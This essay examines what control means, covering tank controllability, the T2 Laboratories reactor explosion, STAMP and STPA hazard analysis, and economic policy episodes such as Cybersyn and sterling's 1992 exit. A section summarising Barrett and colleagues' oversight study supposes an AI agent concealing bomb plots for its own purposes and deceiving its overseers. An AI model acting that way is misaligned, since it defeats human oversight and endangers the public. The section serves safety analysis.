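Suppose that a single valve feeds two identical tanks equally, and that each tank drains through a hole, losing a tenth of its level per minute. If h₁ and h₂ are the levels in metres and u is the rate at which the valve raises them both, then

dh₁/dt = −0.1h₁ + u

dh₂/dt = −0.1h₂ + u

Subtracting one equation from the other gives

d(h₁ − h₂)/dt = −0.1(h₁ − h₂)

The valve term has cancelled out of the equation. If the levels start at 3 metres and 1 metre, the difference shrinks from 2 metres to 74 centimetres in ten minutes and to 10 centimetres in half an hour, whatever the operator does. The operator can bring either tank to any level but can't set the two levels independently. The system also fails Kalman's test. B is the column (1, 1) and AB is (−0.1, −0.1), which lies along the same line, so the rank is 1 when it needs to be 2. The University of Newcastle's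 *Controllability* describes a similar electrical circuit, which is uncontrollable even though the input can bring either of its two state variables to any value.

Adding a second valve, so that each tank has its own, solves the problem. The columns of B are then (1, 0) and (0, 1), the rank is 2, and the operator can hold the levels at 3 metres and 1 metre by setting the valves to 0.3 and 0.1 metres a minute. A single valve lacked the requisite variety for two independent goals. Economists have a similar rule that a government needs at least as many independent policy instruments as it has targets.

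Measurements can fall short in the same way. If the only gauge shows the sum of the two levels, a reading of 4 metres could mean levels of 3 metres and 1 metre, or 2 metres in each tank. Watching for longer doesn't help, because the sum falls at the same rate in both cases. An operator with two valves and this gauge could set the levels independently but couldn't tell whether one tank was about to overflow.

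### What plant engineers mean by controllable

A plant can pass Kalman's test even if its operator can't bring the tanks to the desired levels in practice. Suppose there is again only one valve, but the second tank has a slightly larger hole and loses 11 per cent of its level per minute. The two columns are no longer proportional, so the plant passes. In theory the operator can now bring equal levels to 3 metres and 1 metre by shutting the valve and waiting about 110 minutes while the second tank drains faster, but both tanks would have to start 177 kilometres deep. A quicker route would require the valve to suck water back out, which the test permits because it puts no limits on the inputs. The levels wouldn't stay at 3 and 1 metres either, since any steady setting of the valve eventually leaves the first tank only 10 per cent higher than the second.

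*A Procedure for SISO Controllability Analysis* (Skogestad, 1996) therefore returns to an older and more practical meaning of controllability: a plant is controllable if some controller could keep its outputs within specified bounds, despite disturbances and changes in the plant, using the available inputs and measurements. The paper quotes the control theorist Howard Rosenbrock's observation that most industrial plants fail Kalman's test of controllability but still run quite satisfactorily.

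Controllability in this sense is a property of the plant, so a better operator can't make an uncontrollable plant controllable. The owners have to change the plant, perhaps with a larger buffer tank or a faster sensor, or lower their requirements for it. The concept distinguishes a poor controller from a plant that no controller could manage, two failures that look alike from outside.

Speed is often what decides the matter. Skogestad gives one rule of thumb for how fast a controller must respond to an unstable plant and another for how far a delay slows the response. If a deviation grows in proportion to e^(pt) and it takes a time θ to measure it and act, the two rules together require roughly

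θ < 1/(2p)

If an unchecked deviation doubles every minute, p is 0.69 per minute, so the delay has to be under about 43 seconds. An operator who needs a full minute to read the gauge and turn the valve won't control this process acceptably, however skilled they are. The input must also be strong enough. If a disturbance exceeds the largest available input, the input may reach its limit, and then nothing can stabilise the plant.

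### The point of no return

These limits give loss of control a precise meaning in a plant. The controller loses control when the plant enters a state from which no available action can bring it back without breaking something on the way. The boundary of these states is the point of no return. An alarm alone doesn't mean the plant has crossed it, and a plant can cross it before anyone is harmed.

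A reaction that produces heat is the standard example. In the invented figures below, heat output doubles with every 10 °C rise, while cooling grows only in proportion to the temperature difference between the reactor and its cooling water, which is at 20 °C.

| Reactor temperature | Heat produced | Maximum cooling, two pumps | Maximum cooling, one pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 °C | 40 kW | 120 kW | 60 kW |
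| 90 °C | 80 kW | 140 kW | 70 kW |
| 100 °C | 160 kW | 160 kW | 80 kW |
| 110 °C | 320 kW | 180 kW | 90 kW |

Below 100 °C, an operator can lower the temperature by running both pumps at full power. Above 100 °C, the reaction produces more heat than the pumps can remove, so the temperature rises, which speeds up the reaction and produces heat even faster. This continues until the ingredients run out or the vessel bursts.

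With only one pump working, the point of no return is about 88 °C. A batch at 93 °C can therefore be recovered while both pumps work but is lost if one fails permanently, so the temperature alone doesn't show whether the operator is in control.

A single vessel can also have a different point of no return for each goal. Suppose the plant has an emergency drain that ruins the batch but empties the reactor safely. At 105 °C, the operator has lost control over making the product but still has control over whether the building stands.

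### The explosion at T2 Laboratories

On 19 December 2007 a reactor exploded at T2 Laboratories, a 12-person company in Jacksonville, Florida, that made a petrol additive. The explosion killed four people, injured 32 and threw debris up to a mile. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) estimates that the blast released as much energy as 1,400 pounds (635 kilograms) of TNT.

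To make the additive, an operator heated sodium metal with other ingredients until the sodium melted and a reaction began that produced its own heat. The operator was supposed to turn the heating off at about 149 °C and start cooling at about 182 °C by letting city water into a jacket around the reactor, where the water boiled away. That day, during the company's 175th batch, the temperature kept rising. At 1.23 pm the operator had a colleague phone the two owners to report a cooling problem. One of them, a chemical engineer, came back and went out to the reactor, where he told a worker that he expected a fire and motioned people away. He then returned to the control room. The reactor burst at 1.33 pm, killing him, the operator and two other workers.

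The Board concluded that insufficient cooling was the only credible cause. Its list of possible faults includes a stuck valve, a blocked pipe and a wrong temperature reading. Any one of these could have been enough, because the cooling system had no backup.

Laboratory tests of T2's recipe then revealed two reactions. The intended one, between the sodium and another ingredient, sped up sharply at about 177 °C. Above 199 °C, the sodium also began to react with the solvent, which heated the mixture by about 1,300 °C per minute and burst the test cells. T2's operators normally started cooling only 17 °C below 199 °C.

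The reactor had a safety disk that would rupture and release gas at 400 pounds per square inch. The Board found that once the solvent reaction had begun, a relief device of any size set at that pressure was unlikely to save the reactor. A disk set at 75 pounds per square inch would probably have let the ingredients boil off during the intended reaction, before the solvent reaction could start.

Accident reports seldom document a point of no return this clearly. Still, 199 °C is the latest point at which T2 could have lost control of the reactor, and the actual point may have come earlier. If the cooling had failed in a way that nobody could fix within minutes, the people in the control room may have had no effective action left at 182 °C. The site had a reserve of water, but the operator had no immediate access to it. The owners had also narrowed the range of conditions from which the reactor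 could recover years before, when one of them sized the disk for normal operation and not for a runaway reaction.

They were probably unaware of the solvent reaction. The other owner, a chemist, had made about 110 test batches in a one-litre vessel, which needed no cooling, and none had gone above 193 °C. Three of the first ten full-scale batches overheated unexpectedly. The owners changed the recipe from batch to batch, announced a successful start after the eleventh, and later made the batches a third larger. A design consultant had noted that the process needed a formal study of what could go wrong, but the Board found no evidence that T2 carried one out.

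### Managers and regulators as controllers

STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), the theory of accidents mentioned earlier, leads investigators to look beyond T2's cooling system. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it. Under STAMP, an accident is a failure to enforce a safety constraint, and the loop around the reactor is only the lowest of several control loops. Managers control operators through procedures and training, and regulators control companies through rules and inspections. At every level, the controller needs effective actions, feedback and an accurate picture of what is happening below.

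The Board's findings fit a STAMP analysis well, although its report isn't one. The reactor had to stay below 199 °C, and no one at any level enforced that constraint. An earlier version of T2's procedures told operators to open the water valves fully if cooling failed, but the version in use in 2007 had no instructions for that emergency. The federal rules on process safety didn't cover this step of T2's production, because its ingredients were not on the government's list and the mixture didn't count as a flammable liquid. The Board had earlier studied 167 serious accidents with reactive chemicals and found that more than half involved chemicals that were also outside the federal rules.

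The Board also traced the problem to universities. In a 2006 survey of 180 American chemical engineering departments, only 11 per cent required students to learn about process safety. The Board addressed its recommendations to the engineers' professional institute and the body that accredits their degrees.

Controls can also decay while a plant runs without accidents. Barrett and colleagues report Leveson's warning that organisations grow complacent when they have no accidents, and that the controllers' picture of the plant goes out of date. In her view, investigators who concentrate on the event that set off an accident miss the decay that made it possible. A long run without accidents makes a dangerous process look safe, and T2 had made 174 batches without an explosion.

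A weakness of this approach is that it is easy to apply in hindsight. Once investigators know that 199 °C was the critical temperature, they can find a missing constraint at every level up to the university. The approach is most valuable when people use it before an accident.

In STAMP, loss of control also comes earlier than the point of no return. If a plant's rules limit a reactor to 90 °C and it reaches 91 °C, it has broken a safety constraint, but full cooling may still bring the temperature back down. Sensible engineers set the limit well below the temperature at which cooling would fail, because a warning at that point would come too late. A breach is therefore a good reason to act and doesn't show that acting is useless.

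### Applying the method to AI

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is STAMP's companion method for finding hazards in advance. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then map who controls what and with what feedback, identify how each control action could be unsafe, and look for what might cause this. An action can be unsafe because the controller fails to take it, takes it when it does harm, takes it at the wrong time, or stops it too late or too soon.

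Barrett and colleagues adapted STPA to AI and tried it on an imaginary intelligence agency. The agency uses an AI agent to read suspects' chat messages and alert a human officer to bomb plots. The loss to prevent is a bomb exploding in a crowd, and the hazard is a plot that nobody has identified. Human overseers check samples of the messages, including ones the agent didn't flag, and compare its alerts with intelligence from other sources. They can change its instructions, update it or take it out of service.

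Each kind of unsafe action could also occur here. The overseers might leave a bad agent running, update a good one unnecessarily, act too late, or take an agent out of service and bring it back too soon. Some of the causes are ordinary. The overseers might miscalculate the error rate from their samples, or the plotters might adopt new code words while an update is waiting for approval. Other causes are specific to AI. Adding one search term might change the agent's judgement of unrelated messages. The agent might find patterns that predict plots better than the overseers' terms and stop using those terms, or it might conceal plots for purposes of its own.

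STPA suits AI partly because, like STAMP, it doesn't depend on finding a broken part, as older methods of hazard analysis often do. Barrett and colleagues add that STPA already works for organisations in which a chief executive controls thousands of people who are collectively far more capable than the executive. They concede that AI may differ from people in speed and in how widely it can deceive. That weakens the comparison a good deal, since a chief executive can rely on employees to notice and report one another's misconduct.

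One of their scenarios is hard to classify under the definition based on a point of no return. The controllers know they should take an AI system offline but are unwilling to, because their organisation depends on it. Like the wholesaler that can't do without its ordering agent, they could physically act but can't accept the consequences, and no measurement will settle whether such an action counts as available. Chemical engineers seldom face this question, because hardly anyone would hesitate to sacrifice a batch to save the people in the building.

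Barrett and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their work. They studied human controllers overseeing a system that contains AI while the system is in use, and left out its design and training, AI systems that act as controllers, and collusion between AI agents. They also largely left out the higher levels of management and regulation, though these are a major reason for choosing STAMP. They didn't compare STPA with rival methods, and they say that no method can guarantee finding every hazard. They found the framework straightforward to apply, but they had invented the case themselves.

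The method also doesn't solve misalignment. It can prompt an analyst to consider that an AI system might pursue goals of its own, but it can't show whether a particular system does. Barrett and colleagues suggest that if a future system were impossible to control, the analysis could still be useful by showing the system's designers that they shouldn't build it.

### What the engineering notion assumes

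The engineering notion of control takes the goal as given. The equation dx/dt = Ax + Bu doesn't determine what the levels in the two tanks should be. Someone chooses the levels, and engineers work out whether the valves can produce them. This is reasonable in a plant, where people seldom dispute that the reactor should stay intact. But it leaves out the ability to choose goals, which is half of control in the general sense.

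It also assumes a stable model, in which the matrices A and B stay the same while the controller acts or change slowly enough for engineers to keep up. T2's owners had the wrong model, but the right one could still be found because the chemistry stayed the same. Sodium reacts with that solvent above 199 °C, and the Board's investigators could repeat the reaction in a laboratory after the plant was gone. By contrast, an overseer's experience with an AI system may be a poor guide to its behaviour after the next update.

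Finally, the parts of the plant have no aims of their own. A valve may stick, but not in response to what the operator intends. The people involved with the plant do have aims. T2 relied on selling its product to pay for more raw materials, which gave the owners a reason to keep the reactor running while they adjusted the recipe. A STAMP diagram can include such people and the instructions they receive, but it doesn't predict what they will do when following the instructions would cost them money. Nearly everyone a government tries to steer in a national economy is in that position.

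## Control of a national economy

Economists have still often tried to treat an economy as a plant. The most literal attempt was a hydraulic machine devised in 1949 by A. W. Phillips, a New Zealand electrical engineer turned economist. The flow of water through connected tubes represented national income, and a feedback mechanism represented the government's budget and monetary policy. According to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *The Phillips Machine*, it could solve nine differential equations at once within a few minutes, which nobody could do by hand. The Science Museum Group's *Phillip's Economic Computer* puts the number of machines at about fourteen. The London School of Economics taught with one two-metre-tall machine until May 1992.

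Scobie (2020) points out in *If Bill Phillips were Governor ...?* that Phillips meant the machine for teaching, not for making policy. One of its limits was that it left out expectations. Employers and shoppers constantly adjust to what they think will happen, but the water in the machine couldn't respond to a valve that might be opened next week. The machine did represent the structure of the economy fairly well. Scobie finds a striking similarity between it and the forecasting model that New Zealand's central bank was using in 1997, since both connect households, firms, a government and foreign trade.

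Phillips took up policy in *Stabilisation policy in a closed economy* (1954). Economists at the time usually compared the economy's resting points before and after a policy. Phillips objected that this leaves out the path between the two. Even if the new resting point were excellent, the policy might cause swings on the way there, or make a stable economy unstable.

Suppose output is £10 billion below its target, and the shortfall would shrink by a tenth every quarter if left alone, to £9 billion and then £8.1 billion. An impatient government spends an extra pound for every pound of shortfall, without realising that each extra pound raises the next quarter's output by £2. Output then overshoots the target by £11 billion. The government cuts spending by the same rule and causes a shortfall of £12.1 billion, so each swing is larger than the one before.

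The remedy is a better rule for responding. Phillips borrowed three kinds of response from control engineering: to the size of the present error, to the total error that has built up, and to the speed at which the error is changing. Chatelain and Ralf (2020), in *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy*, count the Taylor rule, which the American economist John Taylor proposed in 1993 as a guide to setting interest rates, as a rule of the first kind. They reduce the problem to one equation, which looks like this with invented numbers:

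next year's inflation = 1.2 × this year's inflation − 0.2 × interest rate

Both quantities are deviations from their normal levels. If the central bank leaves the interest rate alone, excess inflation grows by 20 per cent a year. Raising the rate by half a point for each point of excess inflation slows that growth to 10 per cent a year, while raising it by a point and a half makes the excess shrink by 10 per cent a year. The excess shrinks only if the bank raises the rate by more than one point for each point of excess inflation.

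### Project Cybersyn

Chile's government tried to apply the same ideas to real factories. Salvador Allende, a socialist, became president in 1970, and by the end of 1971 the state had taken over the major mining firms and 68 other important industries, which it then had to manage. Medina recounts in *Project Cybersyn* that Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at the state development agency, wrote to Stafford Beer, a British consultant who applied cybernetics to companies. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

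Their system had four parts. A network of telex machines, many of which had sat unused in storage, would carry daily production figures to the one mainframe computer available. Software would compare the figures with each factory's normal range and forecast whether a change would last, so that officials could concentrate on the factories in trouble. Officials would try out policies on a simulator and meet in an operations room to make decisions. In practice the figures arrived a few days late. Espejo, who worked on the project, writes in *Cybersyn, big data, variety engineering and governance* (2022) that the team called this "almost real time".

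The network was most useful in October 1972, when truck owners went on strike to halt the economy. By Beer's estimate it carried 2,000 messages a day, which helped officials find fuel, trucks and open roads, and Medina thinks it helped the government survive. During a second strike in August 1973, the network could again show which roads were open, but it couldn't stop opponents from attacking the trucks that still ran. By then Flores had concluded that Cybersyn couldn't deal with runaway inflation, falling copper prices or black-market hoarding. A military coup ended the government and the project on 11 September.

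Cybersyn is poor evidence about whether anyone can control an economy. Its builders never finished it, as Medina's *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011) records, and the United States was meanwhile restricting Chile's credit and funding Allende's opponents. But the project improved the government's ability to observe the economy far more than its ability to act on it. Espejo reports a similar criticism of the operations room, which displayed a lot of information but had few means of sending decisions out. The worst disturbances were also deliberate attempts to bring down the government, unlike the overheating of a reactor.

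### Instruments and targets

Even with perfect information, a government would need enough policy instruments to meet its targets. Economists usually put a policy into their equations and calculated the result. In *Interdependence and Consistency of Economic Policies* (1952), the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen instead fixed the results as targets and solved for the policy. His method is the source of the economists' rule that a government needs one independent instrument for each target.

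Suppose a government wants to raise output by 2 per cent and lower inflation by one point. Extra public spending worth 1 per cent of national income raises output by 2 per cent and inflation by one point. A one-point rise in the interest rate lowers output by 1 per cent and inflation by one point. If G is the extra spending and R is the rise in the interest rate, then

2G − R = 2

G − R = −1

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives G = 3, and so R = 4. The government should spend an extra 3 per cent of national income and raise the interest rate by four points. Cutting the interest rate by two points would reach the output target without extra spending, but inflation would rise by two points instead of falling by one. Having two instruments doesn't help if they affect output and inflation in the same proportions. If a one-point rise in the interest rate lowered inflation by only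 half a point, it would have the same effect as cutting spending by half a per cent of national income, and no combination of the two would reach both targets, as with the two tanks that shared a valve.

Chatelain and Ralf note that the rule can be avoided in a system that changes over time, where a single instrument can reach three targets if it reaches each in a different period. This doesn't help a government that wants low inflation and full employment in the same year.

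The calculation also depends on accurate estimates of each policy's effects. Suppose a one-point rise in the interest rate lowers inflation by 0.6 points, not the one point the government assumed. The government spends its 3 per cent, raises the rate by four points and gets the output it wanted, but inflation rises by 0.6 points. To reach both targets it would have to spend an extra 11 per cent of national income and raise the interest rate by 20 points. The rule is still correct, but no elected government would try changes this large.

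### Uncertain effects

In 1967 the American economist William Brainard asked what a government should do if it knows that its numbers may be wrong. Suppose output is 4 per cent below target. A unit of stimulus raises it by 1 per cent on average, but the true effect is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the government applies r units and wants to keep its expected squared miss small, it should minimise

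(4 − r)² + 0.25r²

The first term is the gap the government expects to leave, and the second is the uncertainty its own action adds, which grows with the size of the action. Four units would close the gap on average and give an expected squared miss of 4. The best choice is 3.2 units, which lowers the expected squared miss to 3.2, although the government then expects to fall short by 0.8 per cent.

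More generally, if the effect has mean m and standard deviation s, the best response is a fixed fraction of the response that would be right under certainty:

fraction = 1 ÷ (1 + (s/m)²)

In *A Defense of Moderation in Monetary Policy*, Williams (2013) says that if a policy's average effect is twice its standard deviation, the response should be 80 per cent as strong as under certainty. If the two are equal, it should be half as strong. He stresses that uncertainty doesn't justify inaction, and adds that a central bank with several instruments should use the one it understands best and turn to the others only when it can't push the first any further.

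Uncertainty sometimes calls for stronger action rather than caution. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999) considers a central bank that knows how well its instrument works but not how long a shock will last. If the bank responds strongly and the shock fades sooner than expected, it overshoots, but only briefly. If it responds weakly and the shock lasts, the economy stays off target for a long time. The bank should therefore act more strongly than it would under certainty. At the Bank of England, Batini, Martin and Salmon found in *Monetary policy and uncertainty* (1999) that doubt about the whole form of the model could also justify stronger action. They also note that output figures arrive late and statisticians revise them, and that nobody can directly measure how far output is from its potential.

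Plant engineers face uncertain effects too, but they can usually test a valve they doubt, while a central bank can't rerun last year's recession with a different interest rate. Brainard's result implies that the best policy may deliberately leave a gap between the forecast and the target, so a forecast of missing the target doesn't show that policymakers have lost control, or even made a mistake.

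### People who respond to the policy

In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas gave a reason why more data may not reduce this kind of uncertainty. Equations estimated from past data describe how people behaved under past policies, and a new policy gives them reasons to behave differently. For example, if a government subsidises investment whenever business is slack, firms that notice the pattern will delay investment as a slump approaches so that they can collect the subsidy, which makes the slump worse.

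A related mistake is possible even when nobody's behaviour changes. Suppose that, in the inflation equation above, the central bank has been raising the interest rate by a point and a half for each point of excess inflation. The excess will have been shrinking by 10 per cent a year. An adviser who ignores the bank's part in this may conclude that excess inflation fades by itself and tell the bank to stop raising the rate in response. If the bank does, the excess will grow by 20 per cent a year.

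Chatelain and Ralf think that Lucas overstated his case. They argue that separating the effect of a policy from the underlying behaviour of the economy is difficult but possible, and that control engineers had tools for doing so that economists neglected for years. They cite the United States central bank under Paul Volcker, whose change of policy between 1979 and 1982 turned accelerating inflation into falling inflation. This example is a good answer to the belief that policy can't work, but a weaker one to Lucas's narrower point, which practitioners take seriously. The Bank of England economists calculated an ideal interest-rate rule from British data for 1980 to 1997, and acknowledged that adopting the rule might change the relationships they had calculated it from.

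The same problem could arise with AI. If firms let AI systems set prices and decide whom to hire, decades of data on how human managers reacted to interest rates may become a poor guide to how firms will react. A central bank could then lose some of its control of inflation even if every system did what its owner wanted.

### Plans that people see coming

In optimal control, an engineer works out the best sequence of actions and can recalculate it at any moment. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in 1977 that this can be self-defeating when people anticipate the recalculation. One of their examples is a flood plain where the government doesn't want anyone to build, so it announces that it won't pay for flood defences. But people know that once a town stands there, protecting it will be the best policy, so they build the town and the government pays for the defences.

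Inflation can work the same way. Suppose a government promises 2 per cent inflation. If unions agree to wages on that basis, the government is then tempted to allow 4 per cent, because labour becomes cheaper in real terms and firms hire more people. The unions foresee this and ask for wages that assume 4 per cent from the start. The country ends up with 4 per cent inflation and no extra jobs.

A government in this position would do better if it couldn't change its mind. This complicates the idea that an entity in control must be able to reset its goals, because being free to change a goal later may prevent the government from achieving it. Many countries have given the decision to somebody else. Britain, for example, let the Bank of England set interest rates from 1997. Chatelain and Ralf accept that the problem exists but reject the conclusion that people can never believe a government that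 adjusts its policy to events. A central bank can announce how it will respond to inflation and then do so for years.

### Targets that stop measuring

Phillips is best known for a 1958 study of about a century of British data, which showed that wages rose faster when unemployment was low. Governments took this relationship, known as the Phillips curve, to mean that they could lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. Humphrey (1986) describes how the relationship broke down in the 1960s and 1970s as policymakers tried to exploit it. He gives this as an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical regularity will collapse once the authorities try to use it for policy.

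Goodhart's law is often shortened to the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A hospital that has to treat patients within four hours of their arrival can meet the target by keeping them in ambulances outside, so they don't yet count as having arrived. The figures improve, but an official who relies on them knows less about the hospital than before. A faulty pressure gauge can also mislead a plant's operators, but unlike the hospital, the reactor gains nothing from a good reading.

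Scobie reports an argument by the economists Michael McLeay and Silvana Tenreyro that good policy can hide the Phillips curve. Similarly, when a thermostat keeps a house at 20 degrees, the heater works hard in January and hardly at all in May, and someone who looked only at the records might conclude that the heater has no effect on the temperature. So when the curve disappears from the data, it may mean that the central bank's understanding of the economy has failed, or that the bank is doing its job very well.

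### Scattered knowledge and disputed goals

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Friedrich Hayek argued that no planner could collect all the facts an economy depends on, because many of them are local and short-lived, such as which ship has room for more cargo this week. Prices let people respond to these facts without a planner having to collect them. In Hayek's example, if a tin mine closes or somebody finds a new use for tin, its price goes up, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without knowing why the price rose.

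Computers have made Hayek's argument less decisive. *From Social Simulation to Integrative System Design* (Helbing and Balietti, 2010) predicted that computer simulation of social and economic life on a global scale would become possible within 10 to 15 years. That period has passed, and no government steers its economy with such a simulation. More computing power helps with facts that somebody has already recorded, but a manufacturer may not know how much tin it can do without until the price forces it to find out. Hayek's argument is strong against a government that wants to decide every factory's output, which Chile's did not quite try to do. It is weaker against a central bank that wants to hold inflation near 2 per cent, because the bank can work with far fewer facts.

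Even if a government knew everything, its citizens would disagree about what it should aim for. In Williams's model, this disagreement matters only in some cases. When spending collapses, output and inflation both fall, and lower interest rates help with both. When the price of imported oil jumps, inflation rises, and the central bank can bring it down only by reducing output. The model's ideal policy then depends on λ, the weight the bank gives to output relative to inflation.

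Suppose such a shock adds two points to inflation, and each 1 per cent of lost output takes half a point off.

| Weight on output (λ) | Output lost | Inflation above target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 0 points |
| 0.25 | 2% | 1 point |
| 1 | 0.8% | 1.6 points |

The policy in each row is best for somebody. A pensioner with fixed savings may prefer the first and a builder the last, although they agree on every fact. If inflation is 1.6 points above target, the pensioner may complain that the bank has lost control, while the builder thinks it is managing the economy well.

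### Sterling in September 1992

The British government lost control of the pound's exchange rate in a single day, and AI played no part. Britain had joined the European exchange-rate mechanism in October 1990 and promised to keep the pound near 2.95 German marks, and no lower than about 2.78. The government hoped the link to the mark would bring British inflation down towards German levels. By 1992 inflation had fallen a long way, but Britain was in recession and needed lower interest rates, while Germany kept its rates high to contain inflation after reunification.

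In Tinbergen's terms, the government was one instrument short, because its interest rate had to serve both the exchange rate and the domestic economy. It could also buy pounds with its foreign currency reserves, but only until they ran out. Traders could see this, and anyone who sold pounds stood to lose little if the exchange rate held and to gain a great deal if it fell.

On the morning of 16 September the government raised the interest rate from 10 to 12 per cent, and in the afternoon it announced 15 per cent for the following day. The pound stayed at its lowest permitted rate. Most British mortgages had variable rates, so few traders believed that the government would keep the rate at 15 per cent for long, and the announcement made it look desperate. That evening the chancellor, Norman Lamont, suspended Britain's membership of the Exchange Rate Mechanism. The Treasury later estimated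 that the episode cost about £3.3 billion.

It is hard to say when the government passed the point of no return, because the answer depends on which actions count as available. On the same day, Sweden's central bank raised one of its interest rates to 500 per cent to defend its own fixed exchange rate, which lasted until November. Britain could have tried something similar, at the risk of ruining many homeowners. The same difficulty arises with the wholesaler that doesn't dare to switch off its ordering agent.

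The government's other goals did better. In October 1992 it adopted a target range of 1 to 4 per cent for inflation, and inflation stayed within the range for years. By the end of January 1993 it had cut the interest rate to 6 per cent. The economy grew, and unemployment began to fall in 1993. The exchange rate had only been a means to low inflation and steady growth, and the government probably had more control over both once it no longer had to use the interest rate to support the pound. The two years inside the mechanism had, however, helped to bring inflation down. The funds that had bet against the pound made the profit they sought. The Conservative Party lost its reputation for managing the economy and didn't regain it before its heavy defeat in the 1997 election.

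### Whether anyone can control a social system

Some sociologists would say that the British government never controlled the pound in the first place. The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann described society as a set of systems, such as the economy, politics and law, each of which keeps itself going by its own operations. He called these systems *autopoietic*, or self-producing, a term borrowed from biology. In the economy, payments lead to further payments. A law passed by Parliament affects the economy only by changing what people pay and earn, and what happens next depends on how the economy already works.

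Watson and Brezovec build on Luhmann and hold that outsiders can only perturb a social system. In a passage quoted by Chin and colleagues, they compare political systems to "turbulent ecologies", which are shaped by their history and prone to sudden shifts. Instead of control, they recommend what they call attunement, which means intervening in ways that fit how the system already operates.

The inability to command an economy may not distinguish it from an industrial plant. The operator of a chemical reactor controls it without commanding it, by changing the flow of cooling water and leaving the chemistry to determine the rest. A finance minister often lacks two things the operator has: a good idea of how the process will respond and some assurance that it will respond in the same way tomorrow.

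Chin and colleagues think the dispute is partly about emphasis, because Watson and Brezovec stress the limits on what an outsider can achieve, while Chin and colleagues want to stress the capacity that remains. Their better argument is that without a concept of control we couldn't distinguish a government that can steer towards its goals from one that can't. A central bank that brings inflation back to target within two years is in a different position from one whose currency has become worthless, even if both have only perturbed their economies.

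Britain's tax on sugary drinks shows how shaping conditions can amount to control. The government announced the tax in 2016 and introduced it in 2018, and many manufacturers cut the sugar in their drinks before it began, though nobody had ordered them to. The manufacturers' foresight helped the government here, whereas foresight defeats policy in Kydland and Prescott's examples. The sociologists' scepticism is more plausible for goals such as calming public debate, where nobody has much idea what an intervention will do.

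Dirk Helbing, a physicist who models crowds and traffic, takes a position between the two. He and Balietti accept many of the sceptics' points. Human history happens only once, so nobody can rerun it with a change. Researchers belong to the society they study and alter it by studying it, and the rules by which people interact may change, unlike the laws of physics. Helbing and Balietti are still confident that we can understand society much better, and one use they foresee for that understanding is guided self-organisation. This means setting the rules by which the parts of a system interact, so that a good overall pattern emerges without anyone directing each part.

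Each set of traffic lights in a city can respond to the queues on its own streets instead of following a central timetable. Engineers adjust the rule the lights follow until traffic flows well across the city. They don't control any particular car, but they may have quite good control over the average journey time. This works for traffic because nearly everyone wants shorter journeys. To control an economy this way, people would first have to agree on which overall pattern is good.

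### Between the plant and the economy

Most things people try to control fall somewhere between a reactor and an economy. A power grid is close to the reactor. Its physics is well known, its operators must keep the current at a steady frequency, and a loss of control can be unmistakable, as it was when Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025. But operators also depend on companies that trade electricity and on customers who can change when they use power. If households let AI agents buy power whenever it is cheap, the agents may all buy at once, which would make the grid a little more like an economy.

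Nearly all the parts of a firm that matter are people, but its directors can choose whom to employ and settle most disputes about goals. A school has less freedom because it usually can't choose its pupils' parents or the exams, and teachers, parents and ministers may want different things from it. A head teacher who rewards good exam results may get better results but worse teaching, a small-scale example of Goodhart's law.

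| | Goal | Model | Instruments | Parts that react to policy | What counts as loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial plant | Owners choose it, with little dispute | Stable physics and chemistry | Valves, pumps, heaters | Few, apart from the staff | No available action can bring the plant back |
| Power grid | Steady supply at a set frequency | Stable physics, less certain demand | Power stations, reserves, cutting off customers | Electricity traders and some customers | Operators can't keep supply and demand in balance |
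| Firm | Directors choose it, within the law | Partial, and changes with the market | Budgets, hiring, pay, orders | Staff, customers, rivals | Directors can no longer achieve what they choose |
| School | Teachers, parents and the state may disagree | Rough, and differs between pupils | Lessons, rules, rewards | Pupils, teachers, parents | Depends on the goal, such as order or learning |
| National economy | Disputed, and changes with elections | Uncertain, and changes with policy | Taxes, spending, interest rates, laws | Nearly everyone | Depends on whose goal it is and over what period |

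## Losing the ability to choose goals

Control includes choosing goals as well as achieving them, so someone can achieve every goal they have and still lack control. Suppose the founder of the garden-tool wholesaler leaves a will that forbids the firm to sell anything else for fifty years. The directors may run the firm superbly, but they are pursuing the founder's goal, and they can't switch to furniture even if they decide that the firm's future is there.

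Chin and colleagues distinguish three ways of losing the ability to set goals. An entity may be unable to set any, like a patient in a coma. It may set goals that are out of reach or that defeat its other goals, like an unemployed person who applies only for jobs they are wholly unqualified for and becomes so poor that even modest plans are beyond them. Or it may be unable to give up a goal that no longer makes sense. The boundaries are gradual. For example, a person who has drunk a lot may decide to drive home, but after drinking even more may be unable to decide anything.

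### Belgium's 541 days without a full government

Belgium held an election on 13 June 2010, and its next full government took office on 6 December 2011. Guinness World Records' *Longest time without a government in peacetime* gives the gap as 541 days, or 589 from the previous government's resignation. The main winners were Flemish nationalists and French-speaking socialists, who disagreed about the constitution, work and pensions. While the parties negotiated, the outgoing ministers stayed on as a caretaker government.

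A caretaker government in Belgium may conduct only "current business". According to Lexgo's *Current business* (2010), a legal note from the middle of the deadlock, this covers day-to-day administration, urgent matters where delay would do serious harm, and decisions for which ministers had made the political choices before they resigned. Parliament kept its full powers, so it could still pass laws. According to Brans, Pattyn and Bouckaert's *Taking Care of Policy in Times of Crisis* (2016), the caretakers could adjust a policy and, in principle, switch to different means of pursuing it, but they weren't supposed to change its goals.

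Government departments therefore carried on with the previous year's budget, paid out in instalments. The agency that housed asylum seekers got money for extra places, because housing them was already a goal. But ministers couldn't appoint a new head of the agency, send more troops to Afghanistan or renew long-term plans for the cities, and they had to postpone long-term reforms.

The limits loosened as the deadlock went on. In May 2011, partly to reassure the financial markets, Parliament passed a full budget, the first under a Belgian caretaker government. The caretakers also appointed a new head of the National Bank and, as Bruxelles2's *The Belgian miracle* reports, joined the air strikes on Libya. Lexgo suspected that when they did nothing, the reason was often political rather than legal.

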